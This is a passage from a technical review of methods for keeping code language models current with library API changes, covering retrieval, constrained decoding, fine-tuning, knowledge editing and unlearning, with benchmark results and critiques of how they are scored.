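A second experiment checked the results of the code as well as whether it ran. In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 588 changes to the Rust programming language's standard library and 15 popular third-party packages. For each change, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote tests and a task that requires the changed function without naming it. A solution passes only if it gives the right result in every test.

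Ten models received information about the relevant function in the prompt. On average, they solved 65.8 percent of tasks with newly stabilized functions, 58.2 percent with changed signatures, 40.4 percent with deprecated functions (a category of only about 24 tasks) and 38.0 percent with changed behavior. A change in behavior leaves the function's signature the same, so a call written for the old behavior still looks right and compiles.

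This order is almost the reverse of the one in GitChameleon 2.0, where models worked from memory and did worst on new features and best on changes in behavior. One possible reason is that documentation supplies the name and parameters of a new function, which the model lacks, while a change in behavior may be a single sentence in an otherwise familiar entry. This is only a guess, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, including the programming language.

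Liang and colleagues also compared changes from before and after the knowledge cutoffs of five models:

| Changes released | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoffs | 56.1% | 70.9% |
| After the cutoffs | 32.5% | 41.4% |

Information about the function added 14.8 points for the earlier changes (Rust 1.71 to 1.73) but only 8.9 for the later ones (1.81 to 1.84), where the models needed it more. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of documentation for functions that were in their training data. That is plausible, but the two groups contain different tasks, and the later ones may simply be harder.

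In a separate test on later changes, a retrieval program searched the documentation and GPT-4o mini summarized what it found. The average pass rate of five models rose from 34.9 to 48.4 percent. Liang and colleagues compare this with 57.7 percent for models that received the right information directly, and conclude that retrieval closes about 60 percent of the gap. The comparison is faulty because the 57.7 percent comes from the models' scores on the whole benchmark, which includes many older and easier changes. For later changes alone, the average with the right information was 41.4 percent, though from a partly different set of models. The three models in both tests each did at least as well with retrieval as with the information supplied directly. The main obstacle here was therefore probably using the right entry correctly rather than finding it.

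### Which parts of the documentation help

Chen and colleagues studied Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy, which are less common libraries. Each appears in fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub, compared with more than five million for pandas, a popular library for working with tables. A model's knowledge of a less common library is mostly missing rather than outdated, so these experiments are better evidence about new functions than about changed ones.

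Each task gave the model a few lines of code and the expected output, and the model had to supply a missing call. A task counted as solved if the completed code produced that output. The averages below are for four models from 2024: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and GPT-4o mini.

| Library | No documentation | Five retrieved entries | The correct entry only |
|---|---|---|---|
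| Polars | 18.5% | 59.1% | 75.2% |
| Ibis | 19.3% | 57.1% | 74.2% |
| GeoPandas | 21.6% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| Ivy | 41.4% | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| pandas | 56.3% | 80.0% | 91.0% |

Retrieval sometimes made results worse. With five retrieved entries, the larger Qwen model failed 4.1 percent of tasks that it had solved with none. When a model failed even though the right entry was among the five, it had usually confused the correct function with a neighboring one. In one Polars task, for example, the program retrieved the entries for both starts_with and ends_with, and the model chose the wrong one.

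Chen and colleagues deleted the parts of each documentation entry one at a time and concluded that code examples contribute the most. Removing the description or the list of parameters changed little, but removing the code example cut the larger Qwen model's pass rate with five retrieved entries from 66–82 percent to 22–39 percent, depending on the library.

That conclusion does not hold in general, because in these tests the example in the documentation was also the solution to the task. A model could copy it, and BM25 could hardly find the entry without it. Chen and colleagues themselves ran a fairer test on 133 Ivy functions that have more than one example. They kept the solution out of the entry, left a different example in its place, and gave each model the correct entry:

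| Model | No documentation | Full entry | Entry without example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 79.0% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

Four of the five models did better without the example, and the two weakest gained more than ten points. They had tended to copy the example even where the task called for something else. The fifth model, the only one that reasons before answering, adapted the example to the task. More examples can also help. In one case, the larger Qwen model copied the padding setting "VALID" from the only example, although the task needed "SAME". After Chen and colleagues added four more examples, two with each setting, the model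 wrote the call correctly.

An older study supports the view that most of the useful information is in the signature. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested Python functions for controlling Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. They counted a call as valid if its arguments fit the function's signature. StarCoder2-3B, a small model, wrote valid calls in 41.8 percent of tasks from memory and in 53.2 percent with a description of the function. With only the function's name and its required and optional arguments, about 53 tokens, it reached 86.8 percent. The full documentation raised this only to 88.8 percent but took 685 tokens, which adds to the cost of every request. The measure favors this result, since a list of arguments is exactly what a model needs to fit a signature, and it would not detect whether the model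 misunderstood what the function does.

### Retrieving only when necessary

Retrieval can also make a good model perform worse. Jain and colleagues classed a function as common if it appeared more than 100 times in a large public collection of code. They then gave GPT-4o one retrieved documentation entry for every task, using a retriever deliberately set to return the right entry only half the time. The share of valid calls to common functions fell from 93.7 to 54.6 percent, because the wrong entries led the model away from calls it already knew.

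To fix this, they had the model write a first draft without documentation and retrieved an entry only if the draft failed either of two checks. The first looked up the function's name in an index of all existing functions. The second tested the model's confidence in the name, and the draft failed if the model had assigned any of the name's tokens a probability below 0.8 when generating it.

| Retrieval for GPT-4o | Common functions | Rare functions | All functions |
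|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always | 54.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Only when a check fails | 94.2% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

With the checks in place, the program retrieved documentation for 3.4 percent of common functions and 50.6 percent of rare ones. Constant retrieval caused a larger drop here than it would in most systems. A retriever that was right more than 80 percent of the time did not reduce StarCoder2-3B's performance on common functions, and Chen and colleagues measured far smaller losses with five entries.

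These checks work better for rare functions than for changed ones. An index of the installed version would catch a call to torch.lstsq in PyTorch 1.13, where the function no longer exists, but not a call to torch.linalg.lstsq with its arguments in the wrong order, because that name is valid. The probability check also fails if the model has seen the old usage often enough to assign it a high probability. Coding agents that fetch documentation themselves have the same problem.

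### Version changes as a graph

Ordinary documentation describes one version of a library, so a model updating old code must work out which new function corresponds to which old one. *KCoEvo* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores these correspondences in a graph. Its nodes are modules, classes, functions and parameters, and its edges record how they relate. A program builds the graph for each version by analyzing the library's source code, then links the versions using rules that mark a function as added, retained, removed, renamed or relocated.

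To update a piece of code, the program finds the old function in the graph and follows the links toward the target version. The model writes out this route as a series of steps, such as relocating the function and then changing its parameters. It then writes the new code with the route in its prompt.

Kang and colleagues tested putting documentation into the prompt on migration tasks from VersiCode, a benchmark of code for specific library versions. For updates between two minor versions, the share of answers with exactly the expected call rose from 17.7 to 93.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 72.2 to 100 percent for GPT-5. A stricter measure also requires valid code, the right number of arguments and matching keyword arguments. On that measure, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 16.7 to 53.8 percent and GPT-5 from 46.3 to 92.6 percent.

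The large gap between DeepSeek-V3's scores on the two measures means that it often found the right function but still wrote a faulty program. Neither measure uses a test suite, so even the stricter one does not show that the new code does the same job as the old.

The gains are also less surprising than they look, because the path through the graph more or less contains the name of the new function. Kang and colleagues also tried retrieving similar code from applications, the libraries' source and the programming forum Stack Overflow, but this helped little. They did not try an ordinary change note, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the graph and how much from telling the model what replaced what. The graph also has to grow with every release, and they list the need to update and store it as a drawback.

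### Restricting what the model can write

With all of these methods, the model can still ignore the information in its prompt. Constrained decoding restricts which function calls the model can write. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate program sets the probability to zero for tokens that cannot lead to a permitted call. If the program has a list of the functions in the installed version, the model cannot call a function that the version lacks.

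The simple form of this method can force a model into a bad choice. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to compute the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model's most likely choice, at 57.4 percent, is torch.matrix_rank, which PyTorch no longer has. Its second, at 19.2 percent, is the correct torch.linalg.matrix_rank. The program allows the first token, "matrix", because other valid functions begin with it. After "matrix_", the model would write "rank" with a probability of 99.6 percent, but the program blocks it. The model then has to finish with something like torch.matrix_power, which multiplies a matrix by itself. The restriction raises that function's probability from 0.2 percent to 57.7 percent.

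Li and colleagues solve this by letting the program go back to an earlier token. When it finds that matrix_rank is forbidden, it recalculates the probability of having started with "matrix", which drops from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It then keeps that first token with probability 0.55 / 60.46, about 0.9 percent, and otherwise picks a different one. In most cases the model starts again with "linalg" and generates the correct function.

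They tested the method on 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that exist in the second version only under a longer name. Each task gave the function's old name but not the version in use. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote exactly the right name for the second version on its first attempt, along with results on 1,000 code files from GitHub.

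| Method | Constructed tasks | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| Simple restriction | 18.4% | 35.6% |
| Restriction with backtracking | 54.9% | 49.3% |

The model received no documentation in these tests, only a restriction to valid names. In many cases it had evidently learned the current name and ranked it below the old one. But a list of valid names does not help when a function's behavior has changed or when the model has to choose between two valid functions.

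A full specification of an API makes it possible to restrict a model's output more tightly. Maninger and colleagues worked with web APIs, whose providers often publish a machine-readable description of every address a program can contact and every parameter it can send. They translated these descriptions into rules for the model's output and compared the rules with retrieval on 395 tasks for four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. They tested open models, such as StarCoder2 and Code Llama.

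Without retrieval or the rules, the models wrote a correct request in 13 percent of tasks on average, and 31 percent of the addresses they used did not exist. Retrieval raised the share of correct requests to 22 percent, and the rules raised it to 28 percent. The rules also reduced invented addresses and parameters to zero, which they guarantee if the specification is correct. The best single result came from combining the two methods, with which DeepSeek-Coder 33B wrote correct requests in 67 percent of tasks.

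When the prompt already contained the correct address, retrieval barely helped, while the rules raised the average from 26 to 57 percent. Maninger and colleagues say retrieval failed because the models added optional parameters simply because the documentation listed them. For example, every retrieved entry for the project-management service Asana included a parameter that makes responses easier for people to read, and the models often used it although no task required it.

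The rules also had drawbacks. The share of programs that could run fell from 92 to 81 percent, possibly because the restriction pushed models into unfamiliar ways of writing. In a speed test with StarCoder2, output slowed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, although Maninger and colleagues expect a better implementation to remove most of the delay. A more lasting obstacle is that applying the rules requires changing token probabilities while the model writes. The researchers could not do this with GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released, so they tested that model only without the rules.

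## Experiments that change the model's weights

Anyone can change the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer has released them for download. Only the developer of a closed model can change its weights, along with any customers it offers fine-tuning to, and those customers can use only the kinds of training the service supports. Modest hardware can be enough. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, corrected single facts in models of up to three billion weights in seconds, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Most of the experiments below use models of one to eight billion weights, which are far weaker than current products, so the exact scores probably don't apply to those products.

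### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights themselves, most of which sit in large matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 16. The rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A, so B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Training adjusts 131,072 numbers (2 × 4,096 × 16) instead of about 16.8 million (4,096 × 4,096). The product BA is as large as W, so it can alter every weight, but each row of BA must be a combination of the same 16 rows of A. Since A and B fit in a small separate file, a developer could keep one pair for each library version and load the pair that matches a project.

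Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *CODESYNC*, compared LoRA with other kinds of training on real library changes. They found about 6,000 changed signatures in six Python libraries, for instance between PyTorch 2.0.0 and 2.5.0, and kept the 220 functions, methods and class constructors for which they found at least 15 calls on GitHub. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each call for both the old and the new signature. For example, Flask, a library for building websites, no longer accepts an `app` parameter in `flask.json.load`, so the new version of the call leaves it out. They used ten pairs per function for training, 2,200 in all, and the other five as test questions.

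They trained five open models, each with seven or eight billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA taught the models to imitate the new call. The preference training methods DPO, ORPO and SimPO trained on both calls to raise the probability of the new one relative to the old one. The table gives averages over the five models. Overlap is a BLEU score from 0 to 100, which measures how many short word sequences the model's answer shares with the reference call. The last column shows how much of its original score a model kept on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, with five attempts per exercise.

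| Training | Overlap with the new call | HumanEval score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.6 | 91% |
| LoRA | 14.6 | 97% |
| DPO | 25.1 | 98% |
| ORPO | 24.1 | 96% |
| SimPO | 25.7 | 96% |

The model learned less with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, but it was also damaged less. According to Lin and colleagues, the three preference methods also used LoRA, yet the model learned at least as much with them as with ordinary fine-tuning. Showing the model the old call as a counterexample therefore seems to help more than adjusting more weights.

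Wang and colleagues scored the completed calls with BLEU and did not run them. A valid call with different arguments therefore gets a low score, and a faulty call that resembles the reference gets a fairly high one. A second test, in which the models had to pick the correct call from four options, casts some doubt on how much they learned. Guessing gives 25 percent, and Qwen2.5-Coder rose only from 32.6 to 37.9 percent with the best method. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 31.3 percent to below 8 percent with every method, because after training it no longer followed the instructions for answering.

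In a further experiment on 32 functions, five training examples per function gave poor results, ten gave clearly better ones, and 20 or 50 added little. A function released last week may not have ten calls in public code, in which case a developer would have to write examples or have a model write them from the documentation.

### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing starts from one correction, for instance that the model should complete a certain piece of code with torch.linalg.svd instead of the deprecated torch.svd. MEMIT makes such corrections by calculating a change to the weights directly. It treats certain matrices in the model as a memory: a vector k, the key, goes in, and a vector v, the value, comes out. The calculation has three steps:

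1. A program gives the model the prompt and records the key k that enters the matrix W.
2. It searches for a value v that would make the model write the corrected text.
3. It computes a change Δ so that W + Δ turns k into something close to v, while outputs for ordinary text stay nearly the same.

For several corrections at once, let the columns of K be their keys and the columns of R be the missing amounts, v − Wk. Let C be a weighted sum of kkᵀ over many keys from ordinary text. MEMIT chooses the Δ that minimizes ‖ΔK − R‖² plus a penalty for disturbing the ordinary keys. This is a least-squares problem, like the ones torch.linalg.lstsq solves, and its solution is

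Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

In the simple case of a single correction r with key k, where C is a number c times the identity matrix, the output for any input x changes by r × (k · x) / (c + k · k). If k · k = 4 and c = 1, the edited prompt gets four fifths of the correction. An input at right angles to k gets none of it, but an input that resembles k gets much of it, even if it is unrelated to the function in question. In practice, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers of the model.

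GRACE leaves the weights alone and stores corrections in a table beside one layer. Each entry has a key k, a value v and a radius ε. When a vector h reaches the layer, a program finds the nearest key and uses

output = v if ‖h − k‖ ≤ ε, and otherwise the layer's usual output.

Deleting an entry undoes the correction. But the program has to intervene inside the model, so GRACE also requires access to its internals.

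Lin and colleagues tested ten methods on deprecated functions from eight Python libraries. They used only prompts that the model had completed with the deprecated function three times out of three. After each edit, they tried the same prompt, a version that GPT-4.1 had reworded without changing what the code does, different code that needs the same function, and similar code that involves neither the old function nor the new one. In the first three tests, the model should write the new function's name. In the last, it should write what it wrote before the edit. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder with three billion weights:

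| Method | Same prompt | Reworded | Different code | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| A-GRACE | 96.2% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 97.8% |
| LoRA | 24.0% | 17.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Name substitution | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

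MEMIT hardly worked. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its being designed to edit facts such as who is president of the United States, where a short subject serves as the key, whereas the code before a function call has no such subject. GRACE worked almost perfectly on the exact prompt but failed when the wording changed, presumably because the reworded prompt's vector fell outside the radius. A-GRACE adds a small trained network that moves reworded prompts closer to the stored key, but it still failed about half the time on different code.

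LoRA probably did poorly because of its training settings. Lin and colleagues made 30 passes over each correction with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.005, a hundred times the rate in one of the more successful experiments described below. The 5.5 percent on unrelated code suggests that this training broke the model. AdaLoRA, a variant that gives more trainable numbers to the parts of the model that matter most, did better with the same settings but still changed half of the unrelated answers.

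Lin and colleagues then developed AdaLoRA-L, which edits only some layers. For each layer, they used the average squared gradient to measure how strongly the probability of the new function's name depends on that layer's weights. They left unchanged the layers that scored high for every function, which presumably hold general knowledge, and edited the other layers that mattered for the function being updated. This raised the score on unrelated code from 49.2 to 88.1 percent.

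The last row shows results for the name-substitution program from the 2024 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues. The program leaves the model unchanged, and it did much better than any edit on different code, which is what a programmer would usually be working with.

Every function in the test had been deprecated before the training cutoffs of two of the three models, and all but six before the cutoff of the third. The edits therefore mostly led a model to prefer a function it had probably already seen, which is likely easier than teaching it a new one.

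### Recalling a function and using it

Editing handled arguments better than name substitution on the edited prompts, where AdaLoRA-L reproduced the entire reference line 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for name substitution. On different code, AdaLoRA-L's rate fell to 21.4 percent, slightly below name substitution. The measure is strict, since other arguments may also be valid, but the drop suggests that the edited model had mostly memorized particular lines.

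A function signature is a short string, and training can make a model likely to produce it after a certain prompt. To use the function, the model also has to choose it when the task doesn't name it, match its parameters to the program's variables, and handle what it returns. A model could reproduce torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B) correctly and still pass a program's variables in the old order.

In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) invented 140 changes to ordinary Python functions, so no model could have learned them in training. For example, `isinstance` takes its two arguments in the opposite order, and `max` returns the position of the largest value along with the value. They applied seven editing methods to three models of about seven billion weights each, then tested whether the models could use the changed functions by running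 their programs in an environment where the changes had been made.

A program can pass such a test by avoiding the changed function, for instance by finding the largest value with a loop. Chhetri and colleagues therefore also counted the problems that a model solved by using the new form of the function. They restricted this count to problems where the unedited model had used the function. With five attempts per problem, CodeLlama edited with GRACE solved 41 percent of all problems, but only 13 percent of all problems by using the new form. After fine-tuning a single layer instead, the figures were 40 and 17 percent. GRACE's results on other prompts in the previous experiment suggest that its corrections rarely took effect here, and that the model mostly solved problems as it would have without them.

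On a separate set of problems that require the changed function, no method got any model above 20 percent, while the unedited models had solved 40 to 80 percent with the original functions. All these scores are multiples of ten, so the set probably has only about ten problems. That is too few to rank the methods, but the drop is large for all of them.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found a similar gap with real libraries. Their method is designed for models that a developer has compressed to four bits per weight. Compression rounds each weight to one of a few stored values, so every stored value stands for a whole interval. In a simplified example, a stored 0.3 might represent anything from 0.25 to 0.35. The method moves weights only within these intervals:

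new weight = ŵ + M tanh(s × BA)

Here ŵ is the stored value, M is how far the weight can move in either direction, s is a scaling factor, and BA is a low-rank product, as in LoRA. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, a weight cannot leave its interval, so rounding the changed model gives back the released file exactly. The update is a separate file that an operator can withdraw.

Researchers taught models eight Python libraries, one at a time. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points where the original model had scored below 28 percent, but by only 2.7 points for the one library on which it had scored higher, at 31.1 percent. Training error fell normally for that library too, so a developer cannot tell from a falling training error whether a model has learned a library.

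After training, the models ranked the correct parameter name first 2.7 to 3.6 times as often as chance, while the original models did no better than chance. But on a test that required following a rule for using the library, every model with fewer than 27 billion weights stayed at the lowest level. Liu and colleagues leave open whether picking out parameter names leads to programs that run.

### Unlearning old functions

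Some researchers have tried unlearning, which aims to remove the deprecated call from a model instead of adding the new one. Its simplest form reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the deprecated call less likely.

Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, found that a model trained only to avoid the old function often writes a third one. Their method, CURE, adds a second objective that favors the replacement. Let s⁺ be the average log-probability per token of the code with the new function, and s⁻ the same for the code with the old one. The added term is

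L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both versions are equally likely, L is 0.69. If s⁺ exceeds s⁻ by 2, L falls to 0.13. Training lowers L, so it widens the gap between the two. The average per token keeps longer names from being at a disadvantage.

The CURE study used the 145 pairs of deprecated functions and replacements from the 2024 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite old code with the new functions. It trained four models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. For the three-billion-weight StarCoder2, training used about 11,000 examples of unwanted code and 6,900 pairs. The table shows this model's output on the prompts it was trained on. PROD is an existing unlearning method that CURE builds on.

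| Training | Deprecated function | Replacement | Another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| PROD | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| CURE with PROD | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

The benefit was smaller on new code that already followed current usage, because the models wrote deprecated calls there only 4.9 to 10.8 percent of the time before training. Tran and colleagues identified functions by matching names in the text, so torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A) would count as a success even though its arguments are in the wrong order. StarCoder2's score on HumanEval fell from 18.0 to 15.2 percent, a relative drop of about a sixth, although they describe the loss of general ability as minor.

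Training a model to prefer one replacement can also steer it away from other valid solutions. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that has to decide whether an object is close to its target. Of five completions by the same model, one used the deprecated torch.norm, one used its replacement, torch.linalg.norm, and three took different approaches with functions such as torch.isclose. Those approaches may be good too, so Liu and colleagues argue that training should suppress the old function and leave the alternatives open.

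They compared eight unlearning methods on three small models and added AdaLoRA-L for comparison. Gradient difference gave the best balance. It makes the deprecated completion less likely and, at the same time, trains the model on an acceptable completion that it had written itself for the same prompt. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder on prompts outside its training set:

| Method | Deprecated function | Replacement | HumanEval |
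|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 20.0% | 51.8% |
| Random labels | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Negative preference optimization | 12.9% | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 51.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.7% | 86.2% | 4.3% |

Training on random labels almost eliminated the deprecated functions, but it also destroyed the model's ability to write code. A low rate of deprecated calls is therefore not useful evidence without a test of general ability. Gradient difference did not always increase use of the replacement functions by much. For StarCoder2, their share rose only from 14.5 to 15.1 percent.

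Liu and colleagues also found that functions deprecated after a model's cutoff were considerably harder to unlearn than those deprecated before it. The model was trained only on text that treats the newly deprecated functions as acceptable, and these are the functions that someone updating a released model would most want it to stop using.

### Forgetting

Training on new material can make a model worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. A change to a weight matrix applies to every input. LoRA changes the output for an input x from Wx to Wx + BAx, so training on least-squares functions also changes the output for code that sorts a list, unless A maps that input to zero. If the training examples contain only library calls, the training loss does not penalize this change.

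The results for AdaLoRA-L depend heavily on the number of changes. In the table above, Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score fell from 51.8 to 4.3 percent, and the average loss over three models was about 90 percent. Yet Lin and colleagues, who developed the method, reported almost no loss, with Qwen2.5-Coder going from 46.9 to 46.3 percent. The two groups share three researchers, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely. Liu and colleagues point to the large number of replacements they trained into each model, while Lin and colleagues seem to have evaluated corrections individually. Keeping a model current with a library would be closer to what Liu and colleagues did.

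Chhetri and colleagues tested this directly by applying their invented changes one after another to the same model. On problems that involved none of the changed functions, MEMIT's success rate fell to zero for all three models. Fine-tuning a single layer left 33 to 40 percent. Another method made one model repeat the Python keyword "def" endlessly. GRACE kept 81 to 95 percent, as expected, since it leaves the weights unchanged and acts only near its stored keys.

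The usual remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, which mixes a sample of old material into the new training. *In-Cell Learning*, by Liu and colleagues, trained a model on a series of tasks and measured how much of the first task the model retained after five more updates. Without rehearsal, it kept 19.3 percent of what it had learned, and with rehearsal it kept 84.8 percent. Rehearsal had a larger effect than any other change the paper tested.

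In a series of six tasks with rehearsal, a model with eight billion weights kept at least 92.8 percent of what it had learned from each earlier task, but its recall of new material fell from 76 percent for the first task to 38 percent for the last. Over one full series, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, also dropped by 13.7 points, 8.2 of them after the first task.

Wolf, Rani and Gall (2026), in *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension*, built rehearsal into a method for following a code base over time. They took the recorded changes of 12 popular Python projects and sorted them into ten consecutive periods. From each change, a program generated questions of three kinds, 255,295 in total:

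- **Updated:** questions whose answer changed, such as which arguments a function requires. Each comes with the new answer and the outdated one.
- **Retained:** questions about the same file whose answer stayed the same.
- **Neighboring:** questions close to the change, for instance about a related helper function, whose answer also stayed the same. These serve only for testing.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was trained on one period after another. In each period, it learned to prefer the new answer to the outdated one and was also trained on a sample of retained answers, which should stay the same. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was a relative 18 percent higher on updated questions, twice as high on retained questions, and about one and a half times as high on neighboring questions. Accuracy improved more on questions whose answers should stay the same than on those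 whose answers should change, so the method seems to help mainly by limiting the damage that training does to other answers.

Wolf and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about code, with another language model grading the answers, but they did not test whether it could write code. A model that can explain a function's new signature may still call the function incorrectly. Their method does suit library updates, however, because each release comes with a record of what changed, and most of the library stays the same.

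### Training a model to follow update notes

Changing the weights can also make a model better at using documentation. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act on a note about a library change, so that it would rely less on what it had learned in earlier training. They did not try to store the new functions in the model.

The training data consisted of about 2,000 examples collected from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. GPT-4 wrote an old and a new version of each piece of code, and human experts checked the results. During training, the model received the release note, the target version and the old code, and had to write the new code. The training method was reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight answers at a time, a program scored them, and training made the better ones more likely.

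The score, or reward, had two parts. An answer earned 1 point if it kept the reasoning and the final code in separate marked sections, and lost 1 if it did not. The code itself earned −2 if it was not valid Python. Otherwise its reward was

3.5 × similarity − 1.5

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many characters someone would have to change to get the reference code. A perfect match earned 2 points.

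When both rewards included the check for valid Python, this graded scale improved the test score by 7.4 points, while rewarding only exact matches improved it by 1.1. Wu and colleagues explain that the model learns nothing when all eight answers miss the reference and get the same reward.

The reward never depends on running the code, so a wrong call can still score highly. For example, the call `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)` is 24 characters long, and swapping its arguments changes only two of them. If similarity is the share of characters that need no change, the faulty call has a similarity of about 0.92 and receives 1.7 of the 2 points.

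Wu and colleagues tested on CodeUpdateArena, a benchmark of invented changes to 54 Python functions. The prompt describes the change, and the model has to solve a new problem using the changed function. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt and the score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. For ReCode, it shows the results of the better of two training algorithms.

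| Model | Training | Problems solved | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | ReCode | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | None | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | ReCode | 63.6% | 68.9% |

After this training, the smaller Qwen model did better than the untrained version with 32 billion weights, which solved 75.7 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples barely helped one model and harmed the other. It also reduced the Qwen model's general ability much more, although the published score of 70.2 does not match the published loss of 11.7 points.

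Wu and colleagues also found that, before training, the model often ignored the note. In one case, the note described a new option for measuring angles, and the model misread the unit and wrote the wrong code. Training corrected many such errors. Most of the remaining errors, such as a failure to work out the physics of a pendulum, were unrelated to the update.

The functions in the test did not appear in the training examples, so the model had learned to follow notes in general. This training should not go out of date with the next library release, as a stored signature can. On 20 problems that each involved several changes, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 35 to 60 percent. With the relevant notes in the prompt, the trained model could also update torch.gels directly to torch.linalg.lstsq, skipping the intermediate torch.lstsq. A person or program must still put the right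 note into the prompt.

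## Comparisons of documentation and weight changes on the same tasks

Documentation and training have each helped in separate experiments, but the pass rates do not show which works better because the experiments used different models, libraries and scoring. Since 2024, research groups have compared the two directly by giving one model the same tasks under both conditions, with conflicting results. In some tests, a trained model without documentation beats an untrained model that has it, while in others training barely improves results. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the training material and the prompts.

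### Tasks built from a model's own failures

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, ran the most detailed comparison. They checked recent library releases against ones from before December 2023 and collected the functions, classes and methods that were new or had a changed signature. For each one, GPT-5-mini wrote up to three tasks. A task describes what some missing lines of a program should do, without naming the function, and the model being tested has to write those lines.

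The benchmark includes a task only if the tested model failed all three attempts without documentation and GPT-5-mini could solve it with documentation. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions from 20 Python libraries. The first filter guarantees a score near zero without documentation, and the second raises the score with documentation, so the benchmark somewhat exaggerates the benefit of documentation. However, the first filter changed little, since the model failed 2,145 of the 2,329 candidate tasks.

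A solution passes if the program runs and its calls to the intended function match those in a reference solution. In one task, the model has to use pandas.col, which is new in pandas 3.0, to flag riders whose trips average more than 30 minutes. Older pandas code could flag the same riders, but it would fail the check. The check ignores the program's final output, so a program with a mistake after the call can pass.

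### Examples and signatures

Liu, Peng and colleagues first put information about the right function directly into the prompt, then had a program retrieve that information. The table shows pass rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. "Signature" includes the function's full name and a description of each parameter.

| Information | All functions | New functions | Changed functions | All functions, retrieved |
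|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 43.0% | 39.6% | 58.8% | 25.6% |
| Examples | 67.2% | 68.5% | 61.2% | 44.8% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 49.4% |
| Everything | 71.4% | 70.6% | 74.8% | 51.0% |

"Everything" adds the function's source code and a prose explanation of how it works. The source code alone gave 50.0 percent and the explanation alone gave 3.2 percent. With the explanation alone, the model's code called the right function in only 14 percent of attempts, presumably because the model could not work out the function's name.

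Including a function's signature with the examples adds almost nothing for new functions but ten points for changed ones, because an example may not use the part that changed. In one task, a function from the image-generation library Diffusers had gained a parameter that sets the type of its output. An example that omits this parameter still runs but doesn't show the new option.

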